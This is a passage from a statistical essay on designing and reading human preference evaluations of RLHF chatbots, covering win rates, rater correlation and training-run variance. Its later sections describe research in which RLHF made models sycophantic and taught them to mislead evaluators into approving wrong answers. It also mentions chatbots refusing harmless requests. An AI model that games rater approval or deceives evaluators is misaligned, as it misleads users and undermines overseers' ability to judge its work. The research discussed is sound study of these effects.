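| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.07 |

The 0.19 in the top row is close to the 0.2 that Card and colleagues found by simulation for the same design. With only three raters, their personal preferences cause most of the uncertainty, so having them rate ten times as many items barely helps. Dividing the original 300 ratings among 30 people halves the detectable difference.

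Card and colleagues recommend using more workers per item. In their simulations every worker rates every item, so more workers per item also means more workers in total. The table suggests that the total matters more than the number per item. A study with 30 workers, three per item, can detect a smaller difference than one with ten workers who all rate every item, and it uses less than a third of the ratings.

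Mixed-effects models depend on stronger assumptions than the other methods. They usually treat the rater and item terms as normally distributed, and Card and colleagues acknowledge that treating ratings on a fixed scale this way is imperfect. The model also has to estimate how much raters differ, which it cannot do well with only three raters.

### More conversations or more raters per conversation

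Researchers with a fixed number of ratings can rate many items once or fewer items several times. If they want to know which model people prefer on average, and new items are free, one rating per item gives the lowest variance, because adding items while keeping the numbers of raters and ratings fixed reduces the second term of the variance formula and leaves the others unchanged.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for comparing two binary classifiers, which sort items into two classes. The better classifier is the one that agrees more often with the label most people would choose. With a large enough budget, collecting one human label per item is more likely to identify the better classifier than collecting several per item and using the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and one label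 per item was consistently best.

Cleaner labels don't compensate for having fewer items. Suppose each person gives the correct label 70% of the time. The majority of three people is correct about 78% of the time, which makes the better classifier's expected lead on the test 1.42 times as large. But with three labels per item, the same budget covers only a third as many items, which makes chance variation in the lead about √3, or 1.73, times as large. However accurate each person is, using three labels never increases the expected lead by more than a factor of 1.5, so chance variation always grows more than the lead does.

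The theorem assumes that people label each item correctly more often than not and that their errors do not systematically favour the worse classifier. It applies only to deciding which classifier is better, and Dorner and Hardt exempt precise estimates of accuracy from their advice. A perfect classifier would agree with these labels only 70% of the time, so single labels would badly underestimate its accuracy. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels for a small initial sample, to see where people disagree and whether the instructions need changing.

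The paper gives reward modelling for RLHF as one example of a binary task, so the theorem applies quite directly to comparing two reward models on a set of human choices. It applies less directly to comparing chatbots, where there may be no correct choice. The theorem also treats a prompt on which 55% of people prefer an answer the same as one on which 95% do, although the second is much stronger evidence of a difference in quality.

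Evidence from translation supports the same advice for generated text. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages, with three professional translators for each document. They simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then measured how often every significant difference in the first study had the same direction in the second. For the same number of ratings, rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

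For English-to-German translation, rankings were also about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned versions to raters without restriction. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may apply less well to non-expert raters, and they tested only rankings, not the absolute quality of a system.

New items often add to the cost of dialogue research, because someone has to hold each conversation before others can rate it. If a conversation costs C times as much as a rating, and each rating comes from a different rater, the most efficient number of ratings per conversation is √[C(1 − ρ)/ρ]. If C is 4 and ρ is 0.2, this gives four. A budget equal to the cost of 1,200 ratings would then buy 150 conversations with four ratings each, equivalent to 375 independent ratings. The same budget would buy the equivalent of 240 independent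 ratings with one rating per conversation, and about 208 with 20.

Researchers also need several raters per item when they want to measure disagreement, for example because people's values differ. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that adding raters per item helps more than adding items when researchers score each model by how far its ratings are from human ratings. Adding items helps more when they instead count the items on which each model is closer to the human ratings.

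In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when such simulations keep track of who gave each rating. They used human ratings to create two artificial models. Model A reproduced the ratings, and model B was a copy of A with 30% of its responses randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could show A was better. One version of the simulation drew new raters for every item, while the other kept the same raters across items, so that a strict rater stayed strict.

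In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. When the researchers compared the models' full distributions of answers with the human ones, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation kept the same raters across items. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, it rose from 9 to 20. These numbers are not very stable. When the researchers changed only 20% of model B's responses, keeping the same raters raised the best number from 80 to 100 for the conversations and from 8 to 10 for the comments. The highest number they tried was 100.

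The increase in the total number of ratings is clearer. With the 20% change, both datasets needed 2,500 ratings instead of 1,000. For the social media comments with the 30% change, the number needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when accuracy was measured against the most common human answer. One rater per comment remained best for that measure, which is consistent with Dorner and Hardt's advice.

The simulations of Pandita and colleagues may also make small sets of items look more reliable than they are. The DICES result uses only ten conversations, each rated by 100 people, for 1,000 ratings in total. Ten can be enough in the simulation because the researchers changed model B's responses at the same rate in every conversation, so almost any conversation shows the difference. Real chatbots may differ greatly on medical questions and hardly at all in small talk, and ten conversations could easily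 include no medical ones.

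## What published RLHF studies measured, and what their samples support

The 984 evaluations in the FATE-5 study covered only ten dialogues per method, which the total alone does not show. Similarly, a win rate alone does not show how many people, prompts and trained models it is based on.

Of the four studies in the table below, two are from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their work on RLHF assistants, and two are from a major machine learning conference in 2026. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* introduces COALA, a method of preference training that takes little compute. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a new reward model and used language models to judge the chatbots trained with it.

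| Study | Models compared | Judges | Material | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT and GPT-3 | About 40 contractors | Single answers to customers' prompts | Which output is better? |
| Bai and colleagues | Versions of Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers | Replies in live conversations | Which reply is more helpful and honest? |
| *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* | One Llama model trained in four ways | 107 volunteers | 25 educational questions and 25 film review openings | Which of four answers is most helpful, or most positive? |
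| Yang and colleagues | One Qwen model trained with different reward models | Language models | Sampled prompts from six dialogue test sets | Which response would most people prefer? |

### How the opponent changes a large win rate

Readers can use the 3-point margin of error on InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 to estimate how much data the result represents. Solving the usual interval formula for n gives

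n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03²,

or about 540 independent judgements. Since OpenAI rounded the margin to a whole number, anything from 400 to 780 is possible.

The 3-point margin is too narrow if the researchers calculated it as though every judgement were independent, because the judgements came from 40 contractors, each with their own tastes. This hardly matters for a preference as large as 85%, since even a design effect of ten would widen the interval only to about 76–94%. A 55% win rate with the same margin would be much less secure, because a design effect of four would be enough to bring 50% inside the interval.

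The choice of baseline matters more here. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it did not perform at its best when given only an instruction. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71% (±4 points). In Elo terms, its lead fell by nearly half, from about 300 points to 156, although neither model had changed.

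Neither figure isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT had also learned from answers that contractors wrote. OpenAI's supervised baseline is a better comparison because it learned from those answers without reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4% (±2 points) of comparisons with this baseline. This is still a large preference, and it is more relevant to the value of RLHF than the better-known 85%.

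OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the same baseline. The researchers concluded that public datasets do not reflect how customers use language models. The result supports that conclusion but doesn't show that the public datasets are worse for every purpose. InstructGPT was trained on requests similar to the test prompts, since most of its training prompts came from the same service.

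The evaluation measures conversation much less precisely. Of the prompts OpenAI used to train its reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 8.4% were chat. If the test had the same mixture, about 45 of the 540 judgements would be on chat prompts. The margin of error for chat alone would be roughly 10 percentage points at a win rate of 85% and 15 points at 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the training aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general. They also call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree. More judgements from the same contractors would not have addressed either issue.

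### Ratings from live conversations

Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary use of a chatbot, because crowdworkers judged replies during live conversations. Bai and colleagues counted each choice of reply as a win for one model and converted the wins into Elo scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If model A wins N_A choices and model B wins N_B, the quantity to maximise is

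−N_A log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B)),

where r is a model's Elo score divided by about 174. With only two models, the solution reproduces the observed win rate exactly. With more models, one set of scores has to fit all the pairs as well as possible.

This formula treats every choice as independent, but a typical conversation contained about four choices. Roughly 20 workers had also produced about 80% of the data by the time the researchers drew up a list of preferred workers. If the tests of finished models relied on a similar group, even a slight correlation among each worker's choices would widen the margin of error. For example, if 20 workers make 100 choices each and the intraclass correlation is only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 2,000 choices provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. For a win rate of 56%, the margin of error grows from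 2.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

The researchers discarded comparisons from both the training and test data when a worker was unsure which reply was better. Like dropping ties, this makes preferences look stronger and hides how often workers saw no clear difference.

Elo scores also depend on the test that produced them. Before RLHF, Anthropic's models scored closer together in this study than similar models had in an earlier one. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that the workers may have changed, or may have come to expect more after talking to better models. A 100-point lead therefore may not mean the same thing in different papers.

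### Comparing the assistant with human writers

For the comparison with professional writers, the writers composed whole conversations between a person and an ideal assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply and had two models each write a replacement. One model was trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the other for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers then ranked the writer's reply and the two replacements.

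Each model generated 17 replies, and the researchers used the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. This prevented them from picking the most impressive reply, but it also excluded the worst ones, which a user who receives a single random reply would sometimes get. The test therefore measured the models together with a selection step, while each writer supplied one reply.

Workers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time (57% in the paper's summary) and the helpful-only model to the writers 51% of the time. These figures put the writers 42 Elo points below the first model and 7 points below the second. The implied 35-point gap between the models did not match their scores from live conversations, so the researchers plotted the writers' score as a wide band instead of a single line.

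Bai and colleagues think the inconsistency arose because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations, but it could also be due to chance. Distinguishing a win rate of 56% from one of 51% with 80% power takes about 1,560 independent judgements for each model, and distinguishing 56% from an even split takes about 540.

The researchers describe many of the prompts as "softball questions" and expected their models to be less useful in practice than a skilled human assistant. Collecting more judgements would not have made the prompts more realistic. The result supports the claim that workers found the models' replies about as good as the writers' on these prompts, but not that the assistant had reached the level of a professional.

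### A lead over the runner-up

Many later methods avoid some of the computation that RLHF requires. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. COALA reduces computation further by leaving the original language model unchanged and training a small network on top of it. It formulates the training problem so that an algorithm can reliably find the best solution.

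*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* compares COALA with DPO, a related method called ORPO, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only trains a model to imitate example answers. The 107 volunteers, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry, saw one answer from each method without knowing which was which. They chose the most helpful answer to an educational question or the most positive continuation of a film review. The paper reports each method's share of the choices, with 95% margins of error.

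| | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational questions | 39.1% ± 9.2 | 28.8% ± 8.6 | 15.5% ± 6.8 | 16.6% ± 7.1 |
| Film reviews | 42.7% ± 9.4 | 24.8% ± 8.2 | 20.1% ± 7.6 | 12.4% ± 6.2 |

For the educational questions, the researchers point out that the lower end of COALA's interval, 29.9%, is above the upper ends for SFT and ORPO, and they conclude that COALA's gains are statistically significant. But DPO came second, and its interval extends to 37.4%, which overlaps COALA's. The 9.2-point margin describes uncertainty about COALA's own share. Determining whether COALA beat DPO requires an interval for the difference between their shares.

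The difference has a simple form if each volunteer makes one choice. Give a volunteer a score of +1 for choosing COALA, −1 for choosing DPO and 0 for choosing either of the others. The average score is the difference between the shares, p₁ − p₂. The average squared score is p₁ + p₂, so the variance of the average over n people is

[p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²]/n.

This variance is larger than that for two separate groups of n people, because a volunteer who moves from DPO to COALA lowers one share and raises the other. For the educational questions, COALA leads by 10.3 points and the formula gives a margin of 15.5, so the interval runs from about −5 to 26 points. For the film reviews, the lead is 17.9 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 33. With 107 independent choices, COALA's lead over DPO would be significant for the film reviews but not for the educational questions.

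### People, answers and questions

The volunteers made more than one choice each, however. COALA's overall share of 39.1% could not have come from 107 single choices, since 41 choices would give 38.3% and 42 would give 39.3%. The results for individual questions match 107 answers. For example, on the question about the most valuable work of art, the reported shares correspond to 42 votes for DPO, 33 for COALA, 22 for SFT and 10 for ORPO. If all the volunteers answered all 25 educational questions, that part of the survey collected 2,675 answers.

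The paper's formula uses n = 107, as if a person's 25 judgments contained no more information than one. That would be correct only if each person chose the same method every time. The effective number of judgments is probably higher, so the paper's intervals probably overstate the uncertainty that comes from which volunteers took part. But they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which questions were asked. Everyone judged the same answers, one from each method per question. If COALA happened to give a good definition of a sonata, more volunteers would only confirm that this definition was good.

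The paper prints results for seven of the educational questions, on which COALA averaged about 54% and DPO about 22% (taking DPO's missing share on one question as the remainder). If the overall shares are averages over all 25 questions, COALA must have averaged about 33% on the other 18 and DPO about 31%. Most of COALA's lead would then come from the seven printed questions.

These results also allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of questions matters. On the printed questions, the difference between COALA and DPO ranges from 8.5 points in DPO's favour to 55 points in COALA's. If the other questions vary about as much around their own average, the interval for COALA's lead over DPO runs from about 0 to 20 points. This interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so one that included other sources of uncertainty would be wider.

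The film results are stronger. COALA's average on the seven printed examples is 43%, close to its overall share, and the same rough calculation puts its lead over DPO at about 9 to 26 points. Individual continuations still affect the results a great deal. ORPO received 20.1% of the votes across all the film questions, but 57% for its continuation of a review that began "The director's vision for this movie...", where the other reported shares leave no votes for DPO.

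The educational survey asked volunteers to choose one of four answers, and 32.1% of the choices went to SFT or ORPO. Those choices do not show whether the volunteers preferred COALA or DPO. If about two-thirds of them would have gone to DPO in a direct comparison, DPO would have tied with COALA. That may be unlikely, but asking volunteers to rank all four answers would have shown whether it was the case.

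The survey therefore supports the claim that these volunteers chose COALA's answers more often than those from SFT and ORPO. COALA probably also leads DPO on the film reviews, but a lead on the educational questions is uncertain. The survey does not test general conversation. The film question measures how positive a review is rather than how good the text is, and a very positive review can still be repetitive or implausible.

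### Dialogue results without human raters

Some RLHF papers report preferences without asking people to judge the new chatbots. Yang and colleagues designed a reward model, CausalRM, to ignore features that should not affect a score, such as answer length. They trained one chatbot with it and others with competing reward models. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, then compared the chatbots' answers on prompts from six dialogue test sets. The researchers sampled 1,000 instances for these comparisons to limit the cost.

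The paper contains some human evidence for its claim that CausalRM "demonstrates strong alignment with human preferences" in dialogue. On held-out human choices from Anthropic's dataset, CausalRM predicted the preferred answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for GoalRM, the next-best reward model. But those people had judged replies from older models, so their choices cannot show whether anyone would prefer the chatbot trained with CausalRM. The chatbot comparisons are not direct evidence of human preferences either, because Qwen3-Max was only predicting which answer most people would choose.

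Reporting ties separately makes the results easier to interpret. On test prompts from the same dataset as the training data, the chatbot trained with CausalRM won 42.3% of comparisons with the one trained with GoalRM, tied 41.6% and lost 16.1%. Without the tie and loss rates, a reader might think 42.3% meant that it had lost overall. The win rate is 63% if each tie counts as half a win, and 72% if ties are dropped.

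Yang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two more language models as judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5. CausalRM's chatbot did better on average with all three judges, but the margin varied, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. On the four test sets that differ most from the training data, the chatbot's share of wins against InfoRM, another competing reward model, exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points with DeepSeek as judge, 19 with Qwen and 7.5 with Kimi.

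The paper also gives confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples the test prompts, but they do not match the main results. In the main results, CausalRM's chatbot had a win rate against a standard reward model of above 50% on five of the six test sets and 42.1% on the sixth, for an average of 52.5%. The bootstrap table gives an average of 42.9%. Its interval for wins minus losses runs from 17.2 to 27.7 points, while the main results imply about 38 points. Giving some test sets more weight would explain the mismatch only if nearly all the weight fell on the sixth. CausalRM's chatbot wins more often than it loses in both tables, but readers can't tell which margin is right.

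### Better models and better methods

All of these comparisons are between particular trained models, but papers often use them to argue that one training method is better than another. This is a broader claim because a second training run with the same method and data produces a somewhat different model. The examples come in a random order, and in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers that it generates partly at random.

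In Anthropic's test of "online" training, researchers regularly collected new human comparisons of responses from their latest chatbots, retrained the reward model and then trained new chatbots. Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to the older version, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the preference couldn't be attributed to online training alone. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which two chatbots differed only in their comparison data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of the project, and the other learned from the same number drawn equally from three stages, including the online one.

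Workers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixed data, and the researchers concluded that online training works. The experiment kept data size and settings the same but used only one training run for each dataset. Workers compared several snapshots from each run, so the advantage was not limited to one moment in training. However, snapshots from the same run are affected by the same random factors, so comparing them cannot show whether another run would have the same advantage.

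More raters don't solve this. Suppose researchers train R pairs of models, one with each method, and collect n independent judgements per pair. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true win rate from one pair of runs to another. The average win rate then has a variance of approximately

τ²/R + 0.25/(nR).

Extra judgements reduce only the second term, while extra runs reduce both. The next table assumes that τ is 3 percentage points.

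| Pairs of training runs | Judgements per pair | Total judgements | 95% margin for the method's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 785 | ±6.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | ±6.0 points |
| 5 | 157 | 785 | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | 79 | 790 | ±4.0 points |

With one pair of runs, 785 judgements give the win rate of one trained model over the other to within 3.5 points. But the margin for comparing the methods is 6.8 points, and collecting more than twelve times as many judgements barely reduces it. Dividing the original 785 among five pairs of runs reduces it much more. The margins in the table are for a known τ, and they are wider if researchers have to estimate it from a few runs.

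A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible but on the high side. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* reports automatic win rates over three runs, with standard deviations from below 0.1 to 2.9 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about half the observed value to six times that value. A reported standard deviation of 0.1 points is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.6, and a reported 1 point is compatible with a true value of 6.

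Results with different base models can also support a claim about a method. OpenAI trained InstructGPT models in three sizes, and labelers preferred the outputs of even the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. One lucky training run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the preference. But all three models learned from the same contractors' labels, so the result does not show how much the outcome would change with labels from another group.

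COALA's automatic tests cover more base models than its human survey, which tested answers from only one. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, COALA's length-adjusted average was higher than DPO's for all nine combinations of three base models and three datasets. Some of these leads were tiny, and the nine results are not independent, but they are still broader evidence about the method than the survey.

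Researchers don't always need to make a claim about a training method. A company deciding whether to replace its current chatbot needs to know whether customers prefer the new one, even if a lucky training run helped. It would need several runs if it wanted to use the same method for its next chatbot, or if other developers were going to rely on the result. If repeated training costs too much, as it may for the largest models, researchers can limit their conclusions to the models they tested or repeat the comparison with smaller ones.

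### When a small study is enough

A small study can be convincing if the difference is large. With 20 independent judgements, one model must win at least 15 for the result to be significant on an exact test. If the true preference rate is 85%, as for InstructGPT over GPT-3 without examples in the prompt, the study has about a 93% chance of detecting it. If the rate is 71%, as when GPT-3 is given examples, the chance falls to about 46%. Such a study would be a sensible check on whether instruction training has worked at all, but a poor way to choose between two finished assistants.

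Even a clear result from 20 judgements is imprecise. If 17 favour the new model, the exact 95% interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The researcher can conclude that people prefer the new model, but not that they prefer it 85% of the time. The judgements also have to cover different people and prompts, because twenty choices by one colleague may mostly show that colleague's taste.

Agreement between different kinds of measurement can also strengthen a small study, as it does for COALA's film results. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model trained on film reviews scored 27.6% with COALA and 21.8% with DPO, so the automatic test and the human survey both favoured COALA. The models trained on educational conversations scored almost the same, at 40.9% and 40.7%, which is another reason to doubt the 10-point lead in the human survey.

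The two measures ranked the weaker methods differently. After educational training, ORPO scored 23.9% on the automatic test, AlpacaEval 2, more than twice SFT's 10.9%, but volunteers chose ORPO's answers slightly less often than SFT's. AlpacaEval 2 uses different prompts from the survey, so both results may be correct. Although both measures ranked COALA first, the difference shows that the automatic test cannot simply replace the survey.

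Agreement between measurements is most useful when they are unlikely to share errors. The three language models that judged CausalRM's chatbot used the same instructions and may have similar biases. If all three favour a certain style, their agreement does not show that people like it. A small human study would add more here than a fourth language model, because people are less likely to share the models' errors.

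Small studies are also useful early in a project, when researchers are deciding what to try next. By reading 30 conversations, they can notice that a chatbot refuses harmless requests or repeats itself, and fix the problem without knowing exactly how common it is. A mistaken impression does little harm if a later test can correct it. Bai and colleagues say their research depended essentially on qualitative evaluation, even when they eventually wanted a numerical measure.

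Publishing an exploratory result risks overstating a model's improvement. Suppose a team compares ten versions of a chatbot with its current model, using 100 judgements for each, and none of the ten is actually better or worse. The best-scoring version will still win about 58% of its comparisons on average, because the team has picked the luckiest of ten results. If the team tested that version again with new raters and prompts, its expected win rate would be 50%.

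## When the model has been trained to please its raters

A win rate may not measure quality, even with thousands of independent judgements, varied prompts and repeated training runs. Raters may favour features that have little to do with quality, and RLHF makes this more likely to affect the result because it rewards a chatbot for answers that people approve of, and the human test then measures approval. If the trained chatbot wins more often, its answers may be better, or they may have more of the features that raters approve of whether an answer is good or not.

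### Quality plus bias

The result of a comparison between two models has three parts:

measured margin = quality margin + bias + sampling error

The quality margin is the result the test would give if raters judged only the quality the study is meant to measure. Bias is the effect of everything else that sways them, such as length or flattery. Sampling error depends on which raters and prompts happen to be in the study. Collecting more judgements reduces sampling error but not bias.

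Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good, but B's answers look more thorough, which raises its win rate by 4 percentage points. Raters then choose B 54% of the time.

| Independent judgements | Typical 95% interval for B's win rate | Chance of a significant win for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44–64% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 51–57% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 53–55% | Nearly 100% |

A larger study is more likely to conclude wrongly that B is better, because its confidence interval narrows around 54%, which combines quality and bias, rather than around the correct value of 50%. The standard error equals the 4-point bias at about 156 judgements, and in any larger study the bias is the bigger problem.

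Raters' biases affect a comparison only when the two models differ in the feature the raters are biased about. For example, a preference for long answers gives neither chatbot an advantage if their answers are equally long. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can create such a difference. It analyses an idealised form of RLHF, which multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the optimisation, which increases as the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens.

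Suppose users state a false belief, the starting model endorses it in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsing answer 0.2 points higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.2-point lead corresponds to a 55% preference, so the raters who supplied the training data only slightly favoured agreement. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). With β = 5, the trained model endorses the false belief 54% of the time, and with β = 10 it does so 76% of the time.

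In a human test, this change would look like a negligible improvement, although the chatbot now endorses false beliefs almost twice as often. If raters still favour agreement by 55 to 45 and the models are otherwise alike, the model that agrees 54% of the time beats the starting model in only about 51% of comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. The effect is small if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, because there is little to amplify. In their computational experiments, they often found higher rewards for agreement, and these differences in reward changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

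### Length and formatting

The most detailed measurements of length bias come from Chatbot Arena. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the site added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

As before, r_A and r_B are the models' scores. The new term contains z, the difference in style between the two answers, and γ, which measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

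Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for the number of lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as it usually is for normalised features, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would get about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

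Controlling for all four features changed the leaderboard considerably. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Ranking sites still make such corrections. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the features. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time, since users may prefer an answer because it appeared sooner.

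Formatting can also bias the reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that both human evaluators and reward models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that a reward model can become significantly biased when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

A preference for longer or better formatted answers is harmless if those answers are also correct. But *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. People notice bad grammar as they read, but they have to know a fact or look it up to notice that an answer got it wrong.

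### Agreement with the user

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average than other responses. The difference was the same in a study of hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

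People also choose sycophantic chatbots when they have tried the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. People may therefore pick a different chatbot when asked which they would rather talk to than when asked which helped them more.

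Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that people dislike disagreement more clearly than they like extra flattery. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its instructions. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

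Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the personas, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline. But the baseline was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one test, so its ratings may have had little room to rise.

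With about 50 people per persona, each study had 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more between two personas, so the researchers could have missed a modest advantage for the sycophantic ones. Each participant also met only one persona, while the 500 people in the other experiment could compare three. Both experiments measure what people like, not how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from RLHF.

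### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They had reason to expect this from earlier research, which they cite, in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. To separate approval from quality, they used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

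They compared a model before and after RLHF on 250 randomly sampled questions from each dataset. For the passages, they hired 45 evaluators and kept the 35 who did well enough in training. These evaluators had three minutes per question to read the question, the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. For the code, ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions.

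The table shows the results in percentages. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
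| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases but correctness hardly changed, so a study that measured only approval would have reported three improvements. Even after training on judgements of similar arguments, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

The samples are large enough to support the finding that false positives increased, but too small to show exactly by how much. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, probably about 100 per comparison. With one independent judgement per answer, the margin of error for each increase would be roughly 13 percentage points. Errors also increased for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two passage comparisons and for 90% of the programmers.

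As a check, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for correctness instead of approval, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the type of reward, rather than further training alone, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the software had cut most of each passage before it reached the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether the argument was true. The chatbot therefore had little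 chance of learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern did not return, so the shortened passages cannot fully explain that pattern. The researchers tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation.

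Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the challenge. They argued that such shortening is common in training software and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. But neither condition appears in their paper, which presents the training as standard practice.

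The human results still show that people often accept wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, even when they can read the passage. These results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models, because the training setup made correct answers unusually hard to learn. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strong the effect is in a normal setup.

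### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

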